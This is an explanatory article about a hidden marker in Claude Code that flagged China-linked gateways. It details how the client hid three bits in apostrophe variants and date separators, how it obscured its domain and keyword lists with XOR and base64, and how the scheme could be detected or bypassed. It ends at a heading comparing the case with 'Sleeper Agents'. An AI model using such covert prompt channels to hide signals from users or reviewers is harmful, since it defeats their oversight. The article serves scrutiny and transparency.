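# The hidden tracker in Claude Code and its removal in July 2026

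## What was found in Claude Code and how Anthropic responded

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, added a hidden signal to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The signal flagged users whose traffic passed through servers that Anthropic linked to China, to Chinese AI companies or to people reselling its models without permission. It was a slight change to the punctuation in a sentence giving the date, which hardly anyone would have noticed in normal use. Two developers made it public on 30 June. An Anthropic engineer then confirmed that the code was the company's own, called it an experiment and promised to remove it. Anthropic did so on 1 or 2 July. Alibaba still banned Claude Code from its offices, and a Chinese government cybersecurity platform issued an alert.

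The code's existence is not in doubt, because Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where anyone with enough patience can inspect it. People still disagree about what to call the code and whether Anthropic's reasons for wanting such a signal also justified hiding it.

### A coding agent and the text it sends

Claude Code is a coding agent. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code carries it out by reading files, editing them and running commands on the programmer's computer. The Claude model that works out each step runs on a remote server, so Claude Code (the client) sends a request over the internet whenever it needs the next step. The client adds a system prompt to the user's words, which gives the model instructions and some facts about its surroundings. Users do not normally see this prompt. The model has no built-in access to the current date, so one line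 of the prompt reads "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

Claude Code normally sends requests to api.anthropic.com. Users can change this address, called the base URL, with the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. Doing so is legitimate, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* reference page lists request routing among the things that such settings control. The new address usually belongs to a gateway, an intermediate server that receives requests and passes them on. An employer might run one to track what its staff send. A routing service might use one to offer several companies' models through a single connection, and a reseller might use one to share a pool of Claude accounts among paying customers. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, found that the hidden code took effect only for people who had changed this setting.

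When the base URL did not point to Anthropic, Claude Code compared the address with two hidden lists, one of Chinese and reseller domains and one of names associated with Chinese AI companies. It also checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It then encoded the results in the date line by using one of four near-identical apostrophes in "Today's" and either hyphens or slashes in the date.

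A programmer in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's standard address through a VPN therefore sent an ordinary date line. Some early summaries omitted this condition. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a system that detects "users in China or those using Chinese proxies", which suggests that being in China was enough by itself.

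### The discovery on 30 June

LegitMichel777, a Reddit user, came across the code while trying to restore a feature that Anthropic had disabled. That feature may have been Remote Control, which lets a user continue a session from a browser or phone. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company disabled Remote Control on 29 June for anyone whose base URL pointed at a non-Anthropic server. The connection is a guess based on the timing.

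LegitMichel777 reported that the marker had been in Claude Code since version 2.1.91, and that Anthropic had scrambled the data so that a simple text search would miss it. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the post called the practice "a fundamental violation of user trust". LegitMichel777 argued that because Claude Code has full access to files and the command line, a company willing to do this covertly could do far worse. LegitMichel777 also doubted that the marker was much use against the people Anthropic was after, since a skilled adversary could easily get around the check.

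On the same day, a web developer known as Thereallo published a separate, more technical analysis, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026). Thereallo had been looking through version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons, believing that a program with so much access to a computer deserves inspection. The post reproduced tidied versions of the functions that built the date line, along with the decoded keywords and a sample of the domains. It also reported that the installed copy carried Anthropic's digital signature, timestamped 29 June, which makes it very hard to argue that somebody else had tampered with the program. Thereallo's own machine would have sent an unmarked date because its base URL was not set.

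Others soon confirmed the finding. Schmalbach took the released packages apart and reproduced the altered date lines for several sample addresses. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Someone also filed a complaint as issue 72518 on the project's public GitHub page. Reddit users were more divided. Agentpedia counted about 1,497 upvotes and 312 comments on the most popular Reddit thread about the marker, but only 73 percent of the votes were favourable, which is low for a thread that size. The top commenter dismissed the matter, arguing that everyday software collects much more.

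Reports differ on who found the marker first. The Decoder credits LegitMichel777. Belanger (2026), in the Ars Technica article *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo and does not mention LegitMichel777's Reddit post. Agentpedia also treats Thereallo's analysis as the original. The Decoder is probably right. Schmalbach already had a Reddit post to respond to while checking the code on 30 June, and *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, names LegitMichel777's post as the trigger for the company's own investigation. This evidence does not establish exactly when either post went up.

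Belanger also seems to have treated the two finders as one person. The Ars Technica article attributes the phrase "serious breach of user trust" to the researcher who exposed the code, but the phrase does not occur in Thereallo's post and sounds much more like LegitMichel777's. Thereallo gave a different reason for looking at the code and did not mention Reddit. Most likely, two people found the same code independently, LegitMichel777 published first, and Ars Technica and others worked from Thereallo's later post.

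### Shihipar's reply

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, responded for Anthropic in a short post on X. He described the marker as "an experiment we launched in March" that was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. He wrote that the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". The team had already merged the code change that deleted the marker, and he expected the rollback to be complete with "tomorrow's release".

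Shihipar promptly and fairly plainly told users who had written the code, what it was for and when it would be removed, but not why Anthropic had kept quiet about it. The Decoder found no mention of the check in the release notes for version 2.1.91, and Thereallo had just listed several ways Anthropic could have disclosed it, such as a documented data field or a line in those notes. The obvious guess is that resellers would strip out a marker they knew about. Shihipar did not offer that explanation, though, and it would account for the silence only in part. If better defences had already replaced the marker, secrecy was no longer protecting anything important, and the team could have removed the code and said so before anyone else found it.

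Shihipar also did not say what question the "experiment" was meant to answer, how Anthropic would measure the answer or when the experiment would stop. He did not give the number of users whose requests Claude Code had marked, or say what Anthropic did with the marks it received. Nor did he say what the stronger measures were or when the team had put them in place. Outsiders cannot check his remark that the removal was long overdue, because a team would be expected to delete the code quickly whether it had already meant to or was reacting to online criticism.

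Anthropic said little more in the following week. It did not immediately respond to Belanger's request for comment. The article quotes a statement that an Anthropic spokesperson gave to *The Washington Post*, but the quoted part calls distillation by Chinese laboratories a serious threat to national security and does not address the hidden code. On 7 July, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had still not published a detailed account of what had happened.

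### When the marker arrived

The March date Shihipar gave does not quite match the released software. Schmalbach compared successive versions and found that 2.1.90 simply inserted the date into the sentence, while 2.1.91 used a new function that checked the base URL to determine how to write the sentence. The Decoder dates 2.1.91 to 2 April 2026. Anthropic's changelog has an entry for that day, but it lists no additions or changes concerning the date sentence.

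Agentpedia concluded from this mismatch that the "March experiment" was an unverified phrase that nobody had quoted Anthropic using. That is a mistake, since The Decoder and Malwarebytes both quote Shihipar's words. The end of March and the release of 2.1.91 are also only two days apart. Shihipar may have been thinking of when the team approved the code or tried it internally, or he may have been rounding from memory three months later. For anyone outside the company, 2 April is the date to use because it is based on the software itself.

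The marker had already been in Claude Code for ten weeks when the US government decided on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. This rules out Malwarebytes' suggestion that Anthropic might have added the marker in response to that decision.

Schmalbach checked versions 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196 for the code, and Khan checked three late versions. Neither checked the hundred version numbers between 2.1.92 and 2.1.193, but it is safe to infer that the code was in every version from April to the end of June, because it would be strange for Anthropic to remove it and then put the same code back.

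### When it left

The date the marker was removed is less certain. According to Agentpedia, the version without the marker was 2.1.197, released in the early hours of 1 July. Anthropic's changelog does not support this. Its entry for 2.1.197 is dated 30 June and lists only the launch of a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. A 30 June release is also too early to match Shihipar's promise, because he was replying to a discovery made that day and said the marker would be removed the day after his post.

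*Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026), from the independent release tracker Tech Dev Notes, dates that version to 19:16 UTC on 29 June, before either developer had published anything. This time may be unreliable, because Schmalbach still found 2.1.196 to be the current release on 30 June. Anthropic may also have uploaded the new version some hours before offering it to users. Whichever date is right, 2.1.197 looks like a release planned around Sonnet 5 that happened to come out in the same week as the scandal.

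The next version, 2.1.198, fits better. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) gives its release time as 06:17 UTC on 1 July, which matches Agentpedia's "early hours", so Agentpedia may well have had the right time but the wrong version number. Anthropic's own records agree on the date, since its weekly digest for users, *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), attributes to 2.1.198 several features that the changelog lists under 1 July.

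In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, 06:17 UTC was still late evening on 30 June. If Shihipar wrote his post during the day on 30 June, California time, "tomorrow's release" could mean 2.1.198, which was only hours away, or the release after it. Judging by the order of releases, that next one must be 2.1.199, which is dated 2 July in the changelog. This would explain why some reports give 1 July for the removal and others 2 July.

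Comparing the code of successive versions would show when Anthropic removed the marker, as it did for the start date, but Schmalbach's comparison stops at 2.1.196. The additions and changes in Anthropic's changelog from 30 June to 3 July include nothing about the date line. Anthropic most probably removed the marker in 2.1.198 or 2.1.199, and the common claim that 2.1.197 was already free of it is unconfirmed. The difference hardly matters to users now, because 2.1.199 and all later versions were released on or after the latest reported removal date.

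### The "scary" headline

ZeroHedge, an American financial and political blog, used the word "scary" in its headline about the affair. The word comes from Thereallo's post, which used it to describe coding agents in general, not the marker. Thereallo wrote that these agents "already live on the wrong side of a scary boundary" because they can run commands, install packages, edit files and accidentally expose secrets, and that most developers accept the risk because the tools save them so much work. These risks apply to Claude Code with or without the marker, and to its competitors.

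Thereallo was much milder about the marker itself, calling it "not a malicious feature" but a weird choice for a tool that depends on its users' trust. Thereallo argued that a program with this much access should be boring, and that hidden punctuation makes Anthropic's other privacy assurances harder to believe.

Thereallo had used the word "scary" for the access that people give to coding agents every day, but by 6 July it was being applied to Anthropic's tracking. Belanger's article has a subheading saying that the tracking crossed a "scary boundary", although Thereallo's full sentence appears further down and shows what the word referred to. ZeroHedge's headline makes the same claim as the subheading, so it more likely came from there than from the original post, though ZeroHedge could also have misread Thereallo directly.

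## How the marker was written into the prompt

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody thinks to look for one. Encryption hides what a message says, but anyone who intercepts an encrypted email can tell that it holds a secret. The marker had no key, so it depended entirely on going unnoticed, and anyone who knew what each apostrophe stood for could read it. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis from the security vendor Penligent, points out that the date sentence also had an ordinary reason to be in the prompt, because it still told the model the date.

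Because Claude Code wrote this sentence on the user's computer, outsiders could reconstruct the rules in full. Thereallo and Schmalbach both worked from minified code, in which a build tool has shortened function names to a few letters. The function that wrote the sentence was called Vla in Thereallo's copy of version 2.1.196 and Ola in Schmalbach's Linux copy of the same version. Minification is standard practice for this kind of software, so the odd names are not evidence that Anthropic was hiding anything, but this reasoning does not apply to the scrambled lists.

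### From the base URL to the date

The client first read the base URL. If the user had not set one, it wrote the normal sentence and did nothing more. Otherwise it extracted the hostname, the part of an address that names the server (gateway.example.com in gateway.example.com/v1), and compared it with api.anthropic.com. If the two matched, the check also ended. In both cases the client stopped without looking at the time zone or the lists.

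Only that one name was exempt. A relay program on the programmer's own machine, which developers sometimes use to log or test requests, counted as a custom address. So did a mistyped base URL that was not a valid address. In that case the client had no hostname to compare with the lists, but it still checked the time zone. This hardly matters in practice, because the request could not have reached a server.

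If a custom address was set, the client then checked the computer's time zone, which is usually stored under the name of a city. It looked for Asia/Shanghai, the setting for nearly all of China, and Asia/Urumqi, the local time of Xinjiang in the far west. Because it compared names rather than hours, a computer set to Hong Kong, Taipei or Singapore did not count, even though clocks there agree with Shanghai's. Huxiu's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户。* (2026), a blog post republished by a Chinese business site, explains that this was a shrewd check because developers in China often disguise where their internet traffic comes from but hardly ever change their time zone, since they still want the right time on their screens.

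The time zone is only a setting, so it may not show where the user is. The check would have matched a German engineer who forgot to change a laptop back after a month in Shanghai, and missed a Shanghai programmer who kept the computer on Tokyo time.

The client then checked the hostname against the two lists, encoded the type of gateway in the punctuation of the date sentence, and put that sentence into the system prompt. Thereallo's excerpt shows a nearby sentence that gave the user's email address in plain English whenever the client had one.

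### What was on the lists

The domain list had 147 entries. Schmalbach gives this figure, as does Huxiu's author, who decoded the list from a local installation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ITHome's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on LegitMichel777's post, gives the same number.

Many entries belong to large Chinese internet companies, including Baidu, ByteDance, JD.com, NetEase and Bilibili. Some entries, such as alibaba-inc.com, antgroup-inc.cn and stepfun-inc.com, look more like domains companies use for their own staff than sites the public would normally visit. That fits Huxiu's explanation that big Chinese companies could not register a Claude account for every employee and ran internal gateways instead. Other entries have names that suggest what they sell, such as claude-opus.top, claude-code-hub.app, openclaude.me, anyrouter.top and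 proxyai.com.

A hostname matched if it was identical to an entry or ended in a dot followed by the entry. The entry baidu.com therefore covered ai.baidu.com but not mybaidu.com. Similarly, the entry yunwu.zeabur.app covered one site on a hosting service but not the other sites hosted there.

Under the same rule, the first entry on the list, "cn", matched every hostname ending in .cn, the country domain for China. This included any gateway with a .cn hostname at a university, a hospital or the Chinese branch of a German carmaker. The entry also made antgroup-inc.cn redundant, which suggests that somebody combined the list from several sources without removing overlapping entries.

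The published code labels a hostname "known" if it matches the list, and the entry "cn" is broad enough to match even a gateway set up the same day at a new .cn address. Huxiu describes the list as all the gateways and company domains that Anthropic had collected, which cannot be right for most .cn addresses.

The 11 keywords were deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. Most are the names of Chinese AI companies. "Xaminim" is "minimax" spelled backwards. "Bigmodel" refers to Zhipu's developer platform, "dashscope" to Alibaba's service for accessing its models, and "volces" to ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

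A keyword counted wherever it occurred in the hostname, so it could catch an address that nobody at Anthropic had seen. This looser rule could also match unrelated companies, because "moonshot" is an ordinary English word for an ambitious project and "minimax" is a term from game theory. An American robotics company with "moonshot" in its gateway's address would have received the same apostrophe as DeepSeek.

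The keyword matching also had gaps. The keyword "01ai" does not match 01.ai, the web address of the company it presumably refers to, because of the dot. The client also ignored everything after the hostname, so gateway.example.com/deepseek did not match.

### Eight ways to write the date

Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, has several characters that look like an apostrophe. The client used four of them. With two ways of writing the date, this gave eight possible sentences:

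| What the hostname matched | Apostrophe | Other time zones | Shanghai or Urumqi time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | U+0027, apostrophe | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| A listed domain | U+2019, right single quotation mark | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| A keyword | U+02BC, modifier letter apostrophe | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
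| A listed domain and a keyword | U+02B9, modifier letter prime | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

The marker could hold three bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, giving eight possible combinations (2 × 2 × 2). It included only the result of the comparison, not the hostname itself.

The first of the eight sentences, with a plain apostrophe and hyphens, is the normal one. Everyone using Anthropic's standard base URL sent it, as did anyone outside the Chinese time zones whose custom base URL matched nothing, so the marker did not distinguish between these two groups. Slashes indicated a custom base URL as well as a Chinese time zone, because the client wrote them only when the user had both.

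The characters were quite well chosen to escape notice. Word processors insert U+2019 automatically, so anyone who spotted it would probably not have been suspicious, and a date with slashes looks like a regional format. The other two apostrophes are rare in English text but hard to distinguish from the usual one in many fonts.

The difference is clear only in the underlying bytes, which Agentpedia lists. The ordinary apostrophe takes one byte, U+2019 takes three, and each of the others takes two. The normal sentence is 27 bytes long, and the marked versions are 27, 28 or 29. Penligent warns that a screenshot is poor evidence because it doesn't show the bytes, and that text editors and logging tools may replace one apostrophe with another. Such a replacement could erase the marker, or create one by accident if a gateway changed straight apostrophes to curly ones before passing the request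 on.

KOCPC's *Claude Code exposed for having built-in hidden detection code* (2026), from a Taiwanese technology site, gets this part of the code wrong. It lists U+02BC as the marker for either kind of single match and U+201B, a reversed quotation mark, as the marker for a double match. The code that Thereallo published never writes U+201B, and Schmalbach's test of a double match produced U+02B9. Anyone who searched old logs using KOCPC's version would have missed every listed domain without a keyword, including most of the resellers named above.

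Some examples show how the rules worked together. The addresses ending in .example are invented.

| Computer's time zone | Hostname in the base URL | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | api.anthropic.com | plain | hyphens |
| Berlin | ai.company.example | plain | hyphens |
| Shanghai | ai.company.example | plain | slashes |
| Berlin | yunwu.ai | U+2019 | hyphens |
| Berlin | deepseek-relay.example | U+02BC | hyphens |
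| Berlin | moonshot.ai | U+02B9 | hyphens |
| Shanghai | deepseek.cn | U+02B9 | slashes |

The programmer in the first row lives in China but sent no marker, because the client stopped checking when it found the official address. The employee in Berlin also sent a normal date, but only after the client had run all its checks and found nothing.

An employee like this may not have known about the custom address. According to Anthropic's documentation, administrators can distribute a gateway address to their staff, and Claude Code picks it up at startup without the user setting anything. If the same company had an office in Shanghai, colleagues there would have used the same approved gateway and sent slashes. If the company had moved the gateway to an address ending in .cn, the apostrophe would have changed to U+2019 for everyone, including staff in Berlin.

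The yunwu.ai customer got U+2019 because the address is on the domain list and contains no keyword. The user's location did not affect the apostrophe. A student in Brazil who bought access from yunwu.ai would have sent the same sentence as the customer in Berlin.

The reverse was true of deepseek-relay.example, which was not on the list but contained a keyword. The domain moonshot.ai was on the list and also contained the keyword "moonshot", so it produced U+02B9. Schmalbach tested the last example, deepseek.cn, which matched the domain list only through the "cn" entry.

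U+02B9 did not necessarily mark a stronger link to a Chinese AI company than U+02BC did. Schmalbach found that DeepSeek's own service address, api.deepseek.com, produced U+02BC, so it cannot have been on the domain list. Moonshot is also a Chinese AI company, and its official address produced a different apostrophe only because it was on the list. DeepSeek's omission looks like an oversight by whoever compiled the list.

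### How Anthropic scrambled the lists

Anthropic had obscured both lists in two steps, so neither was readable in the program file. The entry "cn" is short enough to show both steps in full.

The first step was XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Claude Code combined every character with the number 91. The letter c has the number 99, which is 01100011 in binary, and 91 is 01011011. XOR gives 00111000, or 56, which is the number of the character "8". The letter n, number 110, becomes 53, the character "5", so "cn" turns into "85".

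The second step was base64, a common way to write any data using 64 safe characters. It turns "85" into "ODU=". To recover the list, the client decoded the base64 and applied XOR with 91 again, which restores the original letters.

The program scrambled each list as one long string, including the commas. The equals sign in "ODU=" only pads a short ending, so it would not appear after the first entry of a longer list. The opening "cn," becomes "85w" and then "ODV3", which should be the first four characters of the stored domain list.

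Because the lists were XORed and then encoded in Base64, a user who searched the program for "baidu" or "deepseek" would not have found them. Neither would a reseller who searched for its own address to see whether Anthropic had noticed it. Programmers often recognise Base64 on sight and can decode it with one command, but the XOR step leaves the decoded text unreadable.

The scrambling could not hide the lists from anyone who read the code properly. The number 91 and the decoding function were in the same program as the lists, because the client needed them to read the lists. Even without the number, a person could have tried all 256 possible values in a moment. Agentpedia rightly calls the scrambling disguise rather than encryption. It is also hard to think of an innocent technical reason for it, since Base64 makes data about a third longer and the client had to do extra work to read its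 own lists.

Anthropic did not scramble everything. In Thereallo's tidied copy of the code, Asia/Shanghai, Asia/Urumqi and the name of the base URL setting are in plain text. A search for "Asia/Urumqi" might have led a user to the right function.

The scrambling hid the lists from people looking at the program, and the punctuation hid the result from people looking at the requests, including gateway operators. The Huxiu article argues that if the client had sent the time zone openly, people would have seen it in the traffic and removed it. Penligent makes a similar comparison with ordinary telemetry, where a field might be called "gateway_category". A privacy reviewer can find such a field and a company can set its gateway to delete it, but neither is likely to think of deleting an apostrophe.

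### Why a VPN made no difference

A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service they connect to receives that server's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) instead of their own. Many people in China use VPNs to reach foreign services, and several reports gave them the impression that Claude Code could detect what a VPN hides.

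Huxiu opens its technical explanation with how Claude Code recognised Chinese users who had a VPN on. Its answer is partly right, since the code ignored IP addresses. But it presents the time zone and the base URL as separate ways of detecting these users, although the client never read the time zone for users on Anthropic's standard address.

Schmalbach checked directly whether the code detected VPNs. It did not look up the computer's public IP address, examine its network connections, search for VPN software or query the operating system for an active VPN.

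The word "proxy" probably causes part of the confusion. The Decoder wrote that Claude Code had been checking "users with an active proxy". The proxy here is the gateway in the base URL, but many readers would think it means a tool for getting around network blocks, like a VPN.

Translation may have made this worse. The Chinese word *daili* can mean either "proxy" or "agent". ITHome reports that the check ran when the user had turned on the *zhinengti*, a word for an AI agent. That condition makes little sense, because Claude Code is itself an agent. Most likely somebody misread "proxy" as "agent", and the account lost the one condition that limited the check. KOCPC's English version contains the same mistake. It describes the function that reads the gateway's hostname as one that reads "agent information".

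KOCPC's headline goes further and says the code blocked users after detecting IP addresses from particular regions. The published functions wrote a sentence into the prompt but neither detected IP addresses nor blocked users. Any blocking would have had to happen elsewhere. The article correctly explains that the check continued only for users who were not connecting directly to Anthropic. Malwarebytes is also inconsistent. It first says that the marker depended on both the address and the time zone, but in the next paragraph it says that a Chinese time zone triggered the marker.

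Agentpedia states the base URL condition correctly but wrongly lists a VPN among the things that would defeat the marker. A VPN doesn't change the base URL and normally doesn't change the computer's time zone, so a yunwu.ai customer would have sent U+2019 with the VPN on or off.

The claim about VPNs was still close to the truth for many of its readers. Huxiu explains that many Chinese developers could use Claude Code only through a reseller or a company gateway, which meant changing the base URL. If their computers were set to Shanghai time, the client wrote the date with slashes, and using a VPN did not prevent this.

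## What the marker could reveal and what remains unknown

Outsiders can check what Claude Code wrote into the date sentence, but they cannot check what Anthropic's servers did with it, because nobody has published the servers' code or logs. The only account of the marker's purpose comes from Shihipar, and every claim that Anthropic blocked or downgraded people because of the marker is an inference.

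### Who checked the client code

Like Thereallo and Schmalbach, Khan examined the client, checking versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and publishing a report on GitHub. Agentpedia quotes the report's finding that the reported behaviour was "verified true in every material particular". ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) quotes another line, that Claude Code "silently encodes user environmental data into system prompts sent to Anthropic". The client code can't show that the prompts were sent on to Anthropic, because marked requests always went to another party's server first.

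The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reports in *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) that the developer who raised the alarm on Reddit also wrote the GitHub report. If so, LegitMichel777 was only confirming their own work. But Agentpedia names Khan as a separate researcher, which is more likely to be right.

Antiy's AVL Code team also took a copy of the client apart and found the same time zone names, keywords and hostname checks. Antiy last updated its full report on 8 July. In it the company graded the main claims about the affair by strength of evidence, and Penligent did something similar:

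| Claim | Antiy's grade | Penligent's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The client code produced the marker | Moderate to high | Confirmed |
| Anthropic's servers read the marker | Not graded separately | Reasonable inference |
| Anthropic used it to block users, downgrade them or change the model's behaviour | Inference | Unconfirmed that every form of the marker had a use in enforcement |
| The marker was a means of stealing code | Insufficient evidence | Unsupported |
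| The marker raises problems of transparency and trust | Strong | Not graded |

Antiy's first grade is too cautious. The company held back because the code appears only in particular versions, which limits the users the finding applies to but doesn't make it doubtful. Anthropic had also confirmed the code a week earlier.

Antiy's grade for the code theft claim deserves more weight than a neutral party's would, because Antiy had a strong motive to endorse the most damaging claim and did not. It writes openly from the standpoint of China's national security and spends much of its report condemning Anthropic's refusal to serve China.

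Antiy wrongly dates the Reddit post to March 2026, probably because Shihipar said that the experiment began then. LegitMichel777 posted it on 30 June, and a post in March would have come before the first release that contained the marker. Readers who trust Antiy's date would conclude that Anthropic left the marker in place for three months after its exposure, but the company removed it within about two days.

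Even the evidence for the removal comes mostly from Anthropic. Schmalbach and Khan examined no version after 2.1.196, and Antiy reports only that Anthropic planned to delete the code. Belanger states that Anthropic removed the marker but cites no outside test. Anthropic very probably did remove it, since many developers knew exactly which sentence to check, and finding the marker still there would have been a bigger story than the original discovery.

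### What reached Anthropic

Schmalbach reproduced the marked sentences on a computer but did not capture live traffic, and points out that Anthropic could see the marker only if the gateway forwarded the full prompt. Many gateways had no reason to forward it. If a programmer set the base URL to api.deepseek.com to use Claude Code with DeepSeek's own model, the client wrote U+02BC into the date sentence and sent it to DeepSeek. The request ended there, so Anthropic did not receive the marker. The marker reached Anthropic only through gateways that passed requests on to Claude, as both resellers and ordinary company gateways do.

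Thereallo wrote only that Anthropic "probably" read the marker when it arrived. Shihipar's reply makes this close to certain, because the marker could not prevent account abuse unless Anthropic read it. His remark about "stronger mitigations" also implies that the marker was itself a mitigation and not just a way of counting resellers. In *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, a report for the Chinese developer site CSDN, Tu (2026) adds that Anthropic did not deny any of the technical details.

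After receiving the marker, Anthropic could have done almost anything from adding a line to a log to closing the account. Penligent notes that the three bits measure what the client could express and that the server may have ignored some of them, so they don't show what Anthropic did. According to Penligent, Anthropic's public documentation also leaves open whether the server read the marker before or after choosing a model to answer the request, whether Anthropic stored the result with the user's account, and whether a business customer could find it in an audit log.

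Penligent also asked whether DISABLE_TELEMETRY, the setting that turns off Claude Code's usage reporting, turned off the marker. It probably did not, because in Thereallo's copy of the code the functions that built the date sentence checked the base URL and the time zone but no telemetry setting.

### How much three bits can reveal

Three bits can sort people into at most eight groups. Picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, because doubling the number of groups 20 times gives slightly more than a million. The groups here were very uneven, since almost everyone sent the normal sentence, so a rare marker narrowed the candidates more than a common one. If one user in a thousand sent a particular version, receiving it would have reduced a million candidates to a thousand, which is still too many to identify one person.

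A request with the marker also carried an account login or an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to charge. Anthropic already knew whose account it was, so it did not need the marker to identify anyone. The marker added a fact about that account, for example that somebody was using it through a listed reseller from a computer set to Shanghai time.

Anthropic could not easily have learned this from the connection. When a request passes through a gateway, Anthropic normally receives the gateway's IP address. A reseller with a server in Tokyo would make all its customers appear to be in Tokyo, but the slashes in the date would still reveal the time zone setting on each customer's computer.

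When access is resold, the account usually belongs to the reseller, not the person typing. The marker could then help Anthropic find and close the reseller's accounts without identifying the customers. But the nearby sentence contained the user's email address, and a gateway that forwarded it along with the marker would have linked the marker to a person.

A series of requests would reveal more than a single one. If requests from one account switched between hyphens and slashes every few minutes, at least two computers with different time zone settings were probably using the account. This pattern would suggest that the account was shared, since one programmer with a laptop would cause a switch only when travelling. It is unknown whether Anthropic ever compared requests this way.

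The marker was useless for stealing code. The published functions did not open any files. Even if someone had rewritten them to send out data, each request could have carried only three bits, so one kilobyte, roughly half a page of text, would have taken 2,731 requests. A secret route for code would also have been unnecessary, because Claude Code openly sends the model whatever code it is working on.

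### Wrong marks and missed resellers

A German carmaker's Chinese branch might have run an approved gateway at an address ending in .cn. Even if the company paid Anthropic for its access and did not resell it or use Claude's answers to train a model, its requests would have carried the same apostrophe as those from claude-opus.top. Anthropic could not have used the marker to tell the two apart.

This is a plain false positive for engineers in Stuttgart using that gateway, but less clearly so for their colleagues in Shanghai. They would also have sent slashes, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. Flagging them for reselling or distillation, the two purposes Shihipar gave, would have been wrong, but they would have been breaking the regional restriction, which he did not mention.

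A mistake like this would also have affected everyone behind the gateway. If 500 engineers shared it, Anthropic would have received heavy traffic from many people through one flagged address, possibly on a single company key. A busy reseller's traffic looks much the same, so examining more of the carmaker's requests could have made Anthropic more confident that the carmaker was a reseller.

The marker missed resellers too. For example, a reseller in Singapore might have had a new .com address that contained none of the 11 keywords. Its customers in Brazil would have sent the normal date sentence, like people who bought access from Anthropic. Its customers in Shanghai would have sent slashes with a plain apostrophe, and so would the Shanghai staff of any company with an unlisted gateway. Anthropic had built the list into the program, so a newly discovered reseller stayed unlisted until Anthropic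 released another version and people installed it.

A laboratory that collected Claude's answers with its own software would not have run this code. Thereallo objects more broadly that anyone determined to avoid the check could easily have defeated it. This objection is weaker for the three months before 30 June, when few people can have known about the check.

Thereallo's conclusion that the marker "mostly punishes" ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups is too strong. A custom base URL was not enough by itself to change the date sentence, so most of the legitimate setups Thereallo lists, such as internal gateways and research tools, would have gone unmarked outside China. No one has shown that the marker led to a penalty, either.

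Anthropic has not published how many of the marked accounts really belonged to resellers or to people copying the model. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how often the marker was wrong. They also cannot tell whether a mark was good enough evidence to justify closing an account or only a reason to look more closely.

### The account bans of late June

On 1 July, the Chinese blogger whose post Huxiu republished wrote that Anthropic had been closing accounts on a large scale over the previous two days. The blogger reported losing one of two accounts on Max, a paid subscription, and said hardly any Claude users were left in China. Many readers linked the closures to the marker, which had become public at the same time.

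Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), the business site's page for that post, explicitly connects the marker to the bans. According to its summary, Anthropic had screened Chinese users before the bans by tracking them through email and secretly identifying them in the client. The post does not support the claim about email. The blogger describes a tracker in the emails that told people their accounts were closed, and Anthropic could not have used those emails to decide whose accounts to close. Huxiu's only evidence for the claim about the client is that the marker existed.

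The timing fits, but Claude Code had contained the marker since 2 April, so almost any wave of bans that spring, such as one in late April or mid-May, would have fitted just as well.

The marker also covered too few people to explain bans on the scale the blogger describes. Someone who used Claude only through the website never ran the code, and someone who used Claude Code through a VPN at Anthropic's standard address sent a normal date. If Anthropic really closed nearly every account in China, it must have found many of them by other means. According to The Decoder, many Chinese developers signed up with foreign phone numbers and credit cards, and Anthropic could look for suspicious patterns in those without using Claude Code. It may also have used the "stronger mitigations" that Shihipar said were already in place.

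The marker may still have contributed to some of the closures. If Anthropic used it to find a reseller's pool of accounts, closing a few of those accounts would have cut off many customers at once, and it would have looked to them like a mass ban. Antiy treats the data collection, its concealment in the prompt and the large-scale blocking as established, and the causal link between them as an open question. That is the right assessment, although elsewhere in the same report Antiy is more willing to infer that Anthropic used the marker to strengthen its blocks.

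Records of which closed accounts had sent requests through listed gateways would do much to settle this question. Anthropic may have these records but has not published any. Users could gather rough evidence by comparing how often people with and without a custom base URL lost their accounts.

### The comparison with "Sleeper Agents"

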